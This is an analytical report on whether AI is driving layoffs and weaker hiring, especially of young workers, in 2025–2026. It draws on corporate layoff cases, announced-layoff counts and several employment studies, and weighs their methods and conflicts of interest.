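A layoff can be connected with AI in three ways. AI may do the work, so the employer needs fewer people. The company may cut staff to help pay for AI chips and data centres. Or it may publicly cite AI as the reason for cuts it made on other grounds, such as weak sales, earlier overhiring or a move to cheaper countries. More than one of these can apply to the same job. Only layoffs in which AI does the work support forecasts of mass displacement.

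| Company | Date | Size | The company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | January to July 2025 | More than 15,000 jobs | Changing priorities, efficiency |
| Salesforce | Reported in 2025 | Support staff down from 9,000 to about 5,000 | AI agents handle many customer queries |
| Amazon | October 2025 | 14,000 corporate jobs | Less bureaucracy, fewer layers, money for its "biggest bets" |
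| Amazon | January 2026 | 16,000 jobs | The same reorganisation, which some teams had not finished |
| Meta | May 2026 | About 8,000 jobs | The cost of AI infrastructure |
| Microsoft | July 2026 | 4,800 jobs | AI is changing work but not replacing these employees |

### Microsoft and Amazon

Microsoft cut about 7% of its staff in 2025, its largest layoffs since 2014, according to *Satya Nadella on the ‘enigma of success’ in the age of AI* (Lichtenberg, 2025). It cut about 9,000 of those jobs in July. Later that month, in *Recommitting to our why, what, and how*, Nadella (2025) acknowledged to staff the "seeming incongruence" of layoffs at a thriving company. He wrote that Microsoft was investing more than ever in capital expenditure and that its headcount was "relatively unchanged", but he did not write that AI had replaced anyone. He called this "the enigma of success in an industry that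 has no franchise value", apparently meaning that past success does not protect a technology company.

If Microsoft's headcount hardly changed after 15,000 layoffs, the company must have hired nearly as many people as it lost. Longer-term figures also suggest this. Microsoft had 228,000 employees in June 2024 (Shibu, 2025). *Microsoft's 11-developer Cowork team is CEO Satya Nadella's template for a company* (Arshad, 2026) gives a figure of 223,000, about 2% lower, although Microsoft had announced almost 20,000 layoffs in between.

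In July 2026 Microsoft cut another 4,800 jobs and insisted that they were "not being replaced by AI" (Betz, 2026, *Microsoft cuts 4,800 positions, insists jobs 'not being replaced by AI'*). The denial is fairly believable, because most of the cuts were in Xbox and the rest of the games business (Endicott, 2026, *Microsoft cuts 4,800 jobs, says AI is changing how work gets done*), and cuts caused by AI agents would be more likely to start in customer service.

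In October Microsoft offered voluntary buyouts to 60,000 people (Deutscher, 2026, *Microsoft offers voluntary buyouts to 60,000 employees amid AI investments*). Far fewer may accept. Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft offers buyouts to nearly 30% of workforce in ongoing AI shift*, linked the company's shrinking headcount to costs, at a time when it was spending billions on data centres.

Amazon's October 2025 cuts came four months after Jassy's memo forecasting a smaller corporate workforce because of AI. In her letter to staff, Beth Galetti, the head of human resources, instead cited "reducing bureaucracy, removing layers, and shifting resources", according to WYSU's *Amazon lays off thousands of corporate workers* (2025). But she also called AI "the most transformative technology we've seen since the internet", and CRN's *Amazon Confirms 14,000 Layoffs; Says ‘AI’ Innovation Reason For ‘Reducing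 Roles’* treated AI as the reason for the cuts. Two days later, Jassy told investors that the cuts were about culture and not, for now, driven by AI.

TechRound cites a Reuters report that gives more ordinary reasons for Amazon's layoffs, cost cutting and overhiring during the pandemic. Reuters also reported that the total could reach 30,000, which it did in January, when Amazon (2026) announced 16,000 more cuts in a message that did not mention AI. Amazon had probably decided on roughly that total by October. If Amazon's own explanation is right, these 30,000 job cuts don't support Jassy's forecast.

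### Meta's two explanations

Zuckerberg tied Meta's cuts to AI spending more directly than any other chief executive. At a staff meeting on 30 April 2026, he said Meta's "two major cost centres" were computing infrastructure and "people-oriented things", so spending more on one left less for the other, according to The Next Web's *Zuckerberg tells Meta employees the layoffs are about capex, not AI productivity*. He said that staff working more efficiently with AI tools was "not the thing that's driving layoffs", but added, "We'll see how all this stuff trends."

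The day before, he had made a different argument to investors, about AI doing the work. IBTimes UK's *Meta Layoffs* reports him telling analysts that if ten people could now do what had once taken a team of 50 or 100, keeping the larger team was "counterproductive".

Meta's internal plans were closer to what Zuckerberg told the analysts. Katie Paul of Reuters described them in *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026), drawing on internal documents and interviews. In January, Zuckerberg and his senior staff drew up Project OT ("Organisation Transformation"), in which AI would take over much of the daily work of thousands of employees, supervised by small groups of people. Executives explored cutting many teams by up to 60% in two waves, in May and November.

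On the night of 19 May, hours before the first wave of layoffs, Zuckerberg called off planning for the second. *Zuckerberg's plan to replace staff with AI lasted four months* (Stan, 2026) reports that Meta's data suggested AI agents were producing far more code but few more features. Meta confirmed that the project existed and described it as an effort to cut costs, redesign teams and move staff into priority areas.

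Shanklin (2026), in *Meta reportedly abandoned an AI-focused restructuring plan*, concluded that the AI was not good enough. That may be right, but Reuters could not establish why Zuckerberg changed his mind. By then, employees were in open revolt and some investors were questioning what Meta had gained from its AI spending.

Meta went ahead with the May cuts, which removed about 10% of its staff. It also moved 7,000 people into AI roles and closed about 6,000 vacancies. In June Zuckerberg admitted that the company had "made mistakes" in the overhaul (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg admits Meta has 'made mistakes'*).

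In Project OT, Meta planned part of its layoffs around what it expected AI to be able to do by the end of the year. A company that acts on such a forecast can cut jobs because of AI even if AI then falls short.

### Salesforce and IBM

Benioff told a podcast in 2025 that Salesforce had reduced its customer support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000 because AI agents were handling many of the conversations. The claim is plausible. If the number of queries stayed the same, AI would have had to resolve about 44% of them, well below the 67% that Intercom reported for its AI agent, Fin, in 2026. But Benioff was also promoting Agentforce, the product he credited, so he had a reason to overstate AI's role. Salesforce moved some of the staff to other jobs, including sales, so fewer than 4,000 people were laid off.

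In 2023 IBM estimated that it would lose back-office jobs, but in February 2026 it announced that it would triple entry-level hiring in the United States that year. It had rewritten the jobs so that junior staff spent less time on tasks AI could do and more time with customers. PYMNTS reports that the main change at Google, Box and IBM has been a new layer of staff who fit AI into the business.

IBM may still have eliminated the back-office jobs, since the new jobs are different. But its hiring suggests that a company can automate office work and keep recruiting beginners.

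### Telling the causes apart

Companies' explanations are weak evidence on their own, because each has an audience in mind. Four other kinds of evidence help.

| Evidence | AI does the work | AI spending crowds out wages | AI is only the public reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roles cut | Those whose tasks AI already handles | Any, including work AI barely touches | Overstaffed or loss-making units |
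| Output afterwards | Holds up with fewer people | Falls, or remaining staff work harder | Follows sales, whatever AI can do |
| Later rehiring | Few people for the same tasks | Possible once spending slows | Often the same roles, sometimes in cheaper countries |
| Capital spending and payroll | No necessary link | Cuts follow rises in spending | No necessary link |

The roles Meta cut are mixed evidence that AI explains the layoffs. Quartz (2026) lists cuts in Reality Labs, which makes headsets and smart glasses, and in recruiting, sales, global operations and the Facebook division. A company that is closing vacancies needs fewer recruiters whether or not it uses AI. Sales and operations are better candidates for automation.

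Evidence on output is also weak for Meta. Zuckerberg has claimed that AI coding tools raised output per engineer by 30% from early 2025. If that meant 30% more finished products, Meta could make the same number with 23% fewer engineers (1 − 1/1.3). But the internal data suggest it mostly meant more code, in which case the 30% figure can't be used to estimate how many fewer engineers Meta would need.

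Meta's capital spending only partly supports Zuckerberg's explanation. The company planned to spend $125 billion to $145 billion in 2026, up from $72 billion in 2025, according to *Meta laid off 10% of its workforce* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). If each of the 8,000 jobs cost $400,000 a year in pay, shares and benefits, cutting them would save $3.2 billion a year, or 4% to 6% of the increase. Meta also earned $26.7 billion in the first quarter, so it was not short of cash for salaries.

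The saving from job cuts looks larger relative to the extra spending in Meta's accounts, which spread the cost of equipment over its useful life. If that is five years, the extra spending lowers reported profit by roughly $11 billion to $15 billion a year, and the job cuts offset between a fifth and a third of that reduction. Cutting jobs to make room for the spending was therefore mostly a choice about how much profit to show investors. Oracle may have faced a tighter financial constraint. The Next Web reports that it cut up to 30,000 employees in March 2026 to help fund a $156 billion commitment to AI infrastructure.

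Rehiring is probably the hardest evidence to explain away for a company that says AI replaced its workers, but it takes time to appear and can happen abroad. In Australia, the airline Qantas announced 850 job cuts as part of an AI overhaul with the consultancy Accenture, and also moved some office functions overseas. *The AI layoff question* (Duneja, 2026) reports that the Australian Services Union accused Qantas of "using AI to launder their cuts". Critics call this practice "AI washing". If people in another country are now doing the same tasks, AI has not replaced the work, though it may have made the work easier to move.

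Surveys give reason to suspect that AI washing is common. Tangermann (2026) reports in *90 Percent of Execs Say Oops, AI Didn't Help Productivity* that more than 90% of executives in one study saw no effect of AI on employment, and almost as many saw no effect on labour productivity. Mark Ma adds in Fortune's *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (2026) that managers' optimism about AI had no measurable link with productivity, but layoffs tied to AI announcements did. The link with layoffs is hard to interpret because cutting staff automatically raises sales per employee, at least until sales suffer.

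Companies can also understate AI's role in layoffs. A company that wants its staff to adopt AI tools has good reason not to tell them that the tools will eliminate their jobs, and Zuckerberg's differing remarks to analysts and employees are consistent with that motive.

### How the counts work

Most press figures for layoffs "caused by AI" come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that employers hire to help dismissed staff find new work. Each month it totals the job cuts announced by US-based employers and sorts them by the reason the employer gives. It has tracked AI as a separate reason since 2023. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) points out that these totals are not an independent measure of what drove each cut.

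| Period | Cuts attributed to AI | Share of all announced cuts |
|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | 38,579 | 40% |
| October 2026 | 1,265 | 3% |
| November 2026 | 20,992 | 28% |
| January to November 2026 | 142,393 | 21% |

The last two AI figures come from CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese report on Challenger's data, which also gives a total of 214,218 since 2023.

Goldman Sachs economists Sarah Dong and Joseph Briggs found 208,000 corporate layoffs attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026). That is about 15,000 more than Challenger's total for nearly the same period, which is about 193,000 without November. The rough agreement between the two counts is only weak evidence that either is accurate, because both depend on what employers choose to announce.

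The monthly figures jump because a few large announcements dominate them, not because AI's abilities fell between May and October and recovered in November.

### Why the counts can run too high

In November, the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble said it would reduce its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) puts that month's cuts at 16,807 for all consumer products companies and at 15,790 for Ohio, where Procter & Gamble has its headquarters, up from 1,380 in Ohio a year earlier. The company's plan probably accounts for most of both November totals, and perhaps for most of the month's AI total. Its cuts will take about four years and may never reach full size. Some of the automation may be ordinary factory machinery rather than AI.

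The counts also mix causes. Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm, said in April that whether or not AI was replacing individual jobs, it was replacing "the money for those roles". A company that cuts staff to pay for data centres can therefore be counted with one that replaces its phone staff with software.

Some of the 2026 increase in cuts attributed to AI probably reflects a change in the reasons employers gave rather than additional cuts. In the first 11 months, cuts attributed to AI were about 88,000 higher than a year earlier. In technology, the industry that had made most of these claims before November, cuts for all reasons rose by only about 25,000. Across all industries, total cuts fell by 41%, partly because government cuts were so heavy in 2025. AI may have caused cuts that would otherwise have happened for other reasons, or employers may have started citing AI for cuts they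 would have made anyway.

Neither firm subtracts hiring from its layoff count. In the same note, Dong and Briggs estimate that construction employment linked to data centres was 319,000 jobs above trend. Those jobs end when the buildings are finished, and few dismissed office workers are likely to take them.

### Why the counts can run too low

Goldman's count includes only job cuts that employers announce and attribute to AI, so it leaves out hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave. It would exclude Microsoft's voluntary buyouts and the 6,000 vacancies Meta closed, which made up more than 40% of the positions Meta eliminated in May.

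Companies can also keep a layoff from being counted as AI-related by describing it differently. Galetti's October 2025 letter discussed both bureaucracy and AI, so a reader could reasonably attribute Amazon's 14,000 job cuts to either. The choice matters because 14,000 is about a quarter of the 54,836 cuts that Challenger attributed to AI in all of 2025.

Some layoffs that AI makes possible may not have happened yet. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* that Briggs found firms have historically saved automation layoffs for downturns. If they do so again, employers may blame the recession for these cuts, and a count based on their stated reasons would miss them even after they happen.

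Goldman has also tried to estimate AI's effect without relying on announcements. As of June 2026, its model put the net loss in affected industries at about 11,000 jobs a month. Goldman's layoff count has averaged only about 5,000 a month since May 2023, but Challenger's averaged about 12,000 a month over the first ten months of 2026. Challenger's figure is close to the model's partly by luck, because the model can pick up hiring that never happened and Challenger's count includes cuts that AI did not cause.

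## What studies of employment have found

Counts of announced layoffs attributed to AI depend on the reasons employers choose to give. Economists have tried to avoid that problem by comparing the workers and firms that AI affects most with those it affects least. By late 2026, most of their studies had found that AI had not caused a broad rise in American unemployment. Several also found that employers were hiring fewer people in their early twenties for the jobs AI does best, but economists disagreed about how much of that decline was due to AI.

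### Young workers on American payrolls

The most detailed American evidence comes from the payroll company ADP. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used its records to follow between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by the exposure ratings in *GPTs are GPTs* and tracked employment in each group from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. They first published the study in August 2025 and revised it a year later.

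Among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% between 2022 and June 2026 in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI, and rose by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed groups was therefore about 19% lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with the others (1 − 89/110). The same calculation gives 15% for July 2025. The first version of the study had a headline figure of 13%, but that came from a regression that adjusted for changes at each firm, so comparing it with the new 19% exaggerates how fast the gap has grown. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

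The missing jobs are a small part of the total, so new graduates can be in serious trouble while overall employment looks healthy. The two most exposed groups employed about 57% of workers aged 22 to 25 in November 2022, so the 21-point difference in growth equals about 12% of that age group's jobs. The age group makes up less than 10% of the sample, so the shortfall is at most about 1.2% of all jobs in it. Total employment in the sample rose by about 6% over the same period.

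The gap opened because employers hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more. Young workers in highly exposed jobs became less likely to leave them, and their departure rate fell at least as much as that of young workers in the jobs AI affects least. Base pay changed little, though the records leave out bonuses and shares. The fall in hiring resembles the start of the process Axios described in May 2025, in which employers stop creating jobs before they replace anyone. The evidence on dismissals is mixed, since Brynjolfsson and colleagues also cite a study of unemployment claims in California that found signs of more layoffs among exposed graduates.

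The study's best evidence that AI is responsible comes from how people use it. Anthropic sorts conversations with Claude by whether the user hands over a task or works on it with the model. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew about 10 percentage points less for each standard deviation by which an occupation leaned towards handing tasks over. This gap shrank steadily with age. Occupations where people mostly worked with Claude showed no such gap, and employment of workers over 40 grew slightly faster in them. Higher interest rates would not obviously produce that pattern.

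The main weakness of this evidence is that AI's effect is hard to separate from education's. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young workers' employment had grown 18 percentage points less in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI than in the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halved the difference to 9 points, which was barely statistically significant. The smaller figure is closer to the truth if something else has hurt young graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, but it understates AI's effect if AI replaces the kind of knowledge that universities teach.

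A second difficulty is that the decline in exposed jobs started before ChatGPT. Relative to the least exposed occupations, young people's employment in the most exposed ones rose by about 13 points to a peak in mid-2020 and has since fallen by about 30. About 13 points of that fall reversed the pandemic boom. The other 17 took relative employment below its 2018 and 2019 level, so a return to normal cannot explain the whole decline.

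Government surveys also show a smaller gap. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was 13 points in the ADP data but about 2 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero, in the American Community Survey. The two sources show similar gaps in professional, information and financial services, at 21 and 23 points. They disagree in education, health and public administration, where the survey shows young people's employment growing faster in exposed jobs. Changes to the survey's population weights may explain part of this disagreement. The gap is best documented in the office industries that Amodei named in his warning.

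Researchers using other data have also found declines. In *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation*, Ahn and Carollo (2026) combined two US government surveys and found that the chances of finding or switching jobs had fallen more for workers with high AI exposure and adoption than for other groups. SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, points to similar results on young people's hiring in the United States and Britain. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) now updates the payroll figures every month.

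### Danish workers who use chatbots

Exposure ratings show which jobs AI could affect, but not whether people in those jobs use it. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), Humlum and Vestergaard worked with Denmark's national statistics office to survey workers about their use of AI. The survey covered 11 highly exposed occupations, including software developers, customer support staff, lawyers and accountants. They linked the answers to official records of each worker's earnings and hours. The latest round, in late 2024, covered 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces.

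The researchers then compared people who used chatbots with similar people who didn't, before and after ChatGPT arrived. By December 2024 the average difference in earnings and hours was close to zero, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out effects larger than 2%. The result was the same for daily users and for people whose employers paid for the tools and encouraged their use.

Humlum and Vestergaard found that young people's employment fell in exposed Danish occupations, as it did in the American payroll data. But workplaces that encouraged chatbots hired and lost young workers at much the same rate as other workplaces. This challenges the idea that AI caused the decline, because if chatbots were replacing junior staff, employers that encouraged chatbots should have cut back most.

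That challenge is weaker than it first appears. About 40% of workers had used chatbots even where employers did not promote them, so the study compares workplaces with more and less use, not workplaces with and without AI. Employers may also hire fewer juniors because they expect AI to improve, however much they use it now. Meta planned layoffs on that basis in 2026. The study's records end before AI agents were widely used, and only about one in five workers invited to the 2024 survey responded.

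The Danish survey found that work changed even though pay and hours did not. About 85% of chatbot users spent the time they saved on other tasks. At workplaces that promoted the tools, about 17% of users had taken on new kinds of task, such as checking AI output or writing rules for its use, compared with 8% elsewhere. These are small examples of the new tasks that Acemoglu and Restrepo's optimistic case depends on. Chatbot users were also more likely to change occupation, and the earnings of those who did grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed workers. That may be partly because ambitious people are probably more likely both to use chatbots and to change jobs.

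### The mix of occupations

Economists at the Budget Lab at Yale looked for effects of AI across the whole American workforce. Their Brookings article, *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse*, explains that if AI were automating jobs at scale, a shrinking share of people would work in the occupations it can automate. The economists tracked those shares over the 33 months after ChatGPT's release, to about August 2025.

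The shares of people in jobs with high, medium and low exposure to AI stayed steady. Unemployed people were no more likely than before to come from exposed occupations. The mix of occupations changed slightly faster than it had after the arrival of computers and the internet, but the faster change began before ChatGPT's release, so AI is unlikely to be the main cause.

The paper acknowledges that this method can detect only large effects, comparing it to a test that would notice a house burning down but might miss a small fire on the stove. The shortfall of young workers in the payroll sample comes to about 1% of all jobs, which ordinary changes in people's occupations could easily hide.

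The comparison with computers also offers limited reassurance. Computers took decades to change office work, partly because firms had to buy the machines and reorganise around them. Chatbots need no new hardware, but the Yale economists think the greater risk comes from firms redesigning whole workflows so that they can be automated. Few firms had done that by August 2025, and AI labs launched much more capable agents the following winter.

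### Observed exposure and unemployment

In March 2026, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic looked for effects of AI on unemployment. They used observed exposure, the company's measure of the tasks people already do with Claude at work. It counts automated use in full and use in which the person and Claude work together as half, and it weights each task by the share of working time it takes.

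If people hand over to Claude the tasks that fill 40% of a clerk's week and work with Claude on tasks that fill another 20%, the clerk's observed exposure is 40% plus half of 20%, or 50%. Computer programmers scored highest, at 75%, and data entry clerks scored 67%. About 30% of workers scored zero, including cooks, mechanics and bartenders.

Employment growth projected by the US Bureau of Labor Statistics for 2024 to 2034 is 0.6 percentage points lower for every 10-point increase in observed exposure. This link is weak, though the older theoretical ratings have no such relationship with the projections. A projection is also not evidence that AI has already eliminated jobs.

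Massenkoff and McCrory used the government's monthly household survey to compare the unemployment rate of the most exposed quarter of workers with that of workers who scored zero for exposure. The two rates had moved largely together since the pandemic. The exposed group's rate had risen slightly more since ChatGPT's release, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

Anthropic estimates that the comparison would detect a difference in unemployment rates of about one percentage point. The most exposed quarter of a labour force of 170 million is about 42 million people, so AI could have put roughly 400,000 of them out of work without the study detecting it. The study should have detected a doubling of their unemployment rate from 3% to 6%, which would be comparable to the rise during the financial crisis.

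Unemployment is also a poor measure for people starting out. The survey records unemployed people's last occupation, but a new graduate may not have one and may return to university without ever counting as unemployed. Massenkoff and McCrory instead counted how many people aged 22 to 25 started a new job each month. Since ChatGPT's release, their rate of starting jobs in highly exposed occupations averaged 14% below its 2022 level, compared with jobs with no exposure. The result was only just statistically significant, and there was no such fall among workers over 25.

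This result is weak and comes from a small survey, but it matters because the payroll study found the same pattern at the same ages in entirely different data. Massenkoff and McCrory note that the young people who were not hired into exposed jobs may have stayed where they were, taken other work or gone back to school.

When McCrory returned to the subject in July 2026, newer government data still showed no relative rise in unemployment among exposed workers, according to Lichtenberg. Peregian Digital Hub's *Why AI adoption hasn't yet moved the US labour market* (2026) summarises the rest of McCrory's case. Layoffs were at pre-pandemic levels, and workers were not changing occupation faster than before. Output per hour had grown by 2.0% a year since early 2022, up from 1.6% before the pandemic. It had grown faster in industries that had adopted more AI.

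McCrory thought it hard to tell how much of the weaker hiring of young people in exposed jobs came from AI and how much from the slowdown after the pandemic, tighter monetary policy and remote work. The essay's unemployment comparison has the same limitations as the March study. The claim that exposed workers had not become more likely to be unemployed is well supported, but unemployment figures cannot establish the broader claim that AI had not significantly affected the labour market.

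### Firms that spend more on AI

Ramp, which provides corporate cards and bill payment, can see what its customers pay AI vendors. Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026), in *A New Look at AI’s Impact on Jobs*, linked those payments to monthly headcounts that the workforce data firm Revelio Labs builds from online professional profiles. Their sample covers 21,559 American firms from January 2021 to February 2026. A firm counts as an adopter once it spends at least $100 a month on AI for three consecutive months. The high-intensity group is the top third of adopters by early AI spending per employee.

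In the first two years after adoption, headcount at these heavy spenders averaged 10.2% higher than at comparable firms that had not yet adopted. Entry-level headcount was 12.0% higher, and the firms also had more engineers, sales staff and customer service staff. Headcount at the other adopters did not change significantly.

"Heavy" spending was modest, averaging about $34 per employee a month in the first three months, a little more than the $30 list price of Microsoft's Copilot. The firms were small, with 27 employees on average, so a 10.2% rise in employment across all 1,664 of them comes to about 4,500 jobs.

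The remaining adopters spent less than $3 per employee a month but had about 193 employees each, so together they employed about 17 times as many people as the heavy spenders. Entry-level workers' share of headcount fell by half a percentage point at these firms and rose by 1.1 points at the heavy spenders. Most employees of AI-adopting firms in the sample therefore worked at firms where the entry-level share was shrinking.

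Selection is the largest problem for the study's headline result, because firms that adopted AI were already growing faster, at a median of 6.0% a year compared with 1.6% at firms that never adopted. A third of adopters had venture capital backing, against about a tenth of firms that never adopted. Kharazian and colleagues deal with this by comparing early adopters with later ones, which had more similar growth before adoption. Even so, headcount at the heavy spenders differed significantly from the comparison group in three of the 11 months the researchers checked before adoption.

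Matching firms on past growth can't rule out other causes of hiring that coincide with AI adoption. A start-up that has just raised money may buy AI tools and hire 20 people in the same quarter, and the study would count that hiring as an effect of AI. The spending measure makes this error more likely because it divides early AI spending by headcount before adoption, and a firm about to expand may buy more AI per existing employee. The gains were statistically significant only in the information sector, which includes many software and internet companies.

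These headcounts exclude freelancers, so they can rise even as a firm cuts freelancers it no longer needs. An earlier Ramp paper, *Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026), examined whether firms were replacing labour with AI. According to the later study's summary, firms that had spent heavily on online freelancers cut that spending after ChatGPT's release and adopted AI more intensively. For each dollar they cut from freelancers, they spent about three cents more on AI.

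### Net job losses and call centres

Goldman Sachs estimated in June 2026 that AI was reducing employment in affected industries by a net total of about 11,000 jobs a month. The estimate's main weakness is that it depends on how many jobs those industries would have had without AI, which nobody can observe.

At that rate, the losses come to about 132,000 a year, or less than 0.1% of the labour force. They would take more than three years to reach the roughly 400,000 that Anthropic's unemployment comparison could miss. Goldman's estimate is therefore compatible with McCrory's finding of no significant impact.

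Employers expect somewhat larger effects. The Atlanta Fed (2026), a regional branch of the US central bank, helped survey senior executives for a study published in February. The executives reported little effect on employment so far but expected AI to lower headcount by an average of 1.2% over three years. If that held across the roughly 160 million jobs on American payrolls, there would be almost 2 million fewer jobs after three years, an average loss of about 53,000 a month. Executives' plans may change, and the question leaves out new firms that AI might help create.

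Call centres are the industry where AI labs and software vendors have promised the most automation. Revelio Labs (2026), in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, reported in October that call-centre employment worldwide was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots. In the middle-income countries that Revelio studied, half of the workers who left call-centre jobs found other work in customer service, sales or offices, usually for less pay.

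Employment did fall, but a drop of 5.3% in almost three years is slow. Altman told bankers in July 2025 that AI could already do everything a company's support staff could, and Fin was resolving two-thirds of its customers' conversations by March 2026. If most employers had achieved similar results and kept the savings, the industry would have shrunk much faster. The figures have no comparison group, so they can't separate the effect of AI from the effects of weak demand or of customers using apps instead of phoning. Revelio also builds its data from online profiles, which cover some countries and occupations better than others, although it adjusts for this.

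AI may also move call-centre work between countries. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune (2026) that countries can trade labour more easily when AI handles the language barrier. The Philippines may be benefiting, since its industry association says contact centres and business process firms there added about 60,000 workers in 2025. If an American support worker's job moves to someone in Manila who uses a translation tool, AI is partly responsible for that loss, but the number of jobs worldwide would not change.

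### How firms can grow while an occupation shrinks

Ramp's heavy spenders employed 6.3% more customer service staff after adopting AI, while call-centre employment worldwide was falling. Both can be true, because a firm that adopts AI may grow by taking business from firms that don't.

Suppose 100 support companies employ 100 people each. Ten adopt AI, win customers from the rest and grow to 110 people each, while the other 90 shrink to 97 each. Total employment rises from 1,000 to 1,100 at the adopters and falls from 9,000 to 8,730 at the others. An economist comparing the two groups would find that adopters ended up with about 13% more staff per firm, although the 100 companies together had lost 170 jobs. The losses at the other firms would make AI look better for employment, because they widen the gap between the two groups.

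The Ramp study is good evidence that some productive companies hire more people, as Huang argued, but it doesn't measure what happens to their competitors. The Danish comparison of chatbot adopters with others would show no effect if AI led every employer in an occupation to hire fewer juniors, whether or not the employer used chatbots.

Growth can also hide a change in who gets hired. A software company might hire ten more salespeople and four fewer junior programmers, increasing its headcount but reducing young people's employment in an occupation exposed to AI. Revelio Labs' *AI Labor Market Tracker* (2026) reports that in the United States, demand for the most exposed roles is falling relative to the least exposed, while headcount is growing faster at firms that have adopted AI.

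### Selection, interest rates and over-hiring

Three explanations other than AI recur in this research. Firms and workers that use AI may differ in other ways from those that don't. The US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out, and higher rates usually slow hiring. Many companies, especially in technology, had also hired too many people during the pandemic and later cut back. Each study is vulnerable to these explanations in different ways.

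| Study | Selection | Interest rates | Over-hiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | ADP's sample leans towards larger, surviving firms | Adjusting for them barely changes the result | Compares with late 2022, soon after the boom |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Adopters may differ in ways that change over time | Matter only if they hit adopters harder | Matters only if adopters had over-hired more |
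| Brookings (Yale) | Little, because it covers the whole workforce | Can change the mix of jobs by themselves | Could explain change that began before ChatGPT |
| Anthropic | Exposed workers earn 47% more on average | May hurt the comparison group more | Measures young people's hiring against 2022 |
| Kharazian and colleagues | Severe: adopters were already more technical and growing faster | Can affect funding for both AI and staff | Firms that had over-hired may adopt later |

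Interest rates are a weaker alternative explanation to AI than they first seem. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the occupations most sensitive to rates, such as construction, tend to have little exposure to AI. High rates should therefore have hurt employment more in the less exposed occupations, which would hide job losses from AI rather than look like them. Adjusting for sensitivity to rates changed the 18-point gap by only a tenth of a point. However, the adjustment uses pre-2020 estimates that mostly reflect goods-producing industries, so it may not capture how higher rates affected technology companies that relied on cheap funding.

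Over-hiring explains the early part of the decline better than it explains what followed. If technology firms were only correcting earlier over-hiring, the gap should have closed once they had finished, and removing them from the data should have shrunk it. But the gap was still widening in June 2026. Leaving out computer occupations hardly changed it, and removing technology firms reduced it only slightly.

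A general slump in hiring could also hurt young people most, because they have no job to keep while employers put off hiring. The Roosevelt Institute's *The AI Job-Pocalypse Hasn’t Happened, but the Youth Unemployment Crisis Is Already* (2026) points out that hiring of teenagers for seasonal work slowed even in industries that AI barely touches. But a general slump doesn't explain why employment of people aged 22 to 25 rose by about 10% in the less exposed occupations. Disrupted education and remote work remain more serious alternative explanations. Managers may find it harder to train new staff they rarely see in person, and the jobs people can do at home are often ones that AI can help with.

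### Who produced the evidence

Massenkoff and McCrory both work at Anthropic, which sells AI. Ramp, which HRD's *Companies spending most on AI are hiring faster than everyone else* describes as an AI finance platform for businesses, also has a commercial interest. Revelio sells workforce data, including measures of AI's effects. Two of the Ramp study's three authors work at Ramp, and the third works at Revelio. In their conclusion, they advise young people choosing between similar employers to "choose the one that is using AI", which is much more confident than their evidence allows.

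The other researchers have weaker ties to the industry. ADP supplied the Stanford economists' data, supports their lab and had the right to review the paper for confidential information. Humlum and Vestergaard received funding from two centres at the University of Chicago. Goldman Sachs does business with technology companies and their investors.

Yale's economists and the Danish researchers, who have no AI to sell, also found little overall effect, so these interests don't explain the main pattern of results. Anthropic published a finding that undercut its chief executive's forecast, and it also reported the weak sign of harm to young workers. The Ramp result most needs confirmation from people without a product to sell, because no other study here finds gains that large.

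It is hard to study AI and employment without relying on the AI labs' data. Much of this research uses exposure ratings from a team that included OpenAI staff, including the Stanford economists' grouping of occupations and Anthropic's own measure. The Stanford economists' evidence about automation comes from Anthropic's records of how people use Claude. If those records are wrong about when people hand over a task, several studies share the error.

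### The official figures for November 2026

American unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026 and payrolls fell by 6,000 jobs, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026). Unemployment had been 4.2% in June. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts payroll jobs by surveying employers, and calculates unemployment by asking households who is working or looking for work. The unemployment rate can therefore fall while payrolls shrink if people retire, leave the country or stop looking.

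The figures are good evidence that AI had not caused mass unemployment by then. For unemployment to reach 10%, the low end of Amodei's forecast, by May 2030, the number of unemployed people would have to rise by about 240,000 a month, roughly 22 times Goldman's estimate of monthly net job losses.

Productivity was not rising unusually fast either. The Bureau reported in November that output per hour outside farming was 2.1% higher than a year earlier, close to the average McCrory gave for the years since 2022. If firms were replacing large numbers of workers without losing output, output per hour should be rising quickly.

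The monthly numbers could easily miss smaller effects. The margin of error on the payroll change is more than 100,000 jobs in either direction, so a loss of 6,000 is indistinguishable from a small gain, and Goldman's 11,000 a month would be too small to detect. A single month's figure also can't show the cause, since employers stop hiring for many reasons.

The headline unemployment rate is least informative about the people for whom the evidence of harm is strongest. For example, a 23-year-old who wanted to be a programmer but works in a shop counts as employed.

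## How far incentives explain the changes in position

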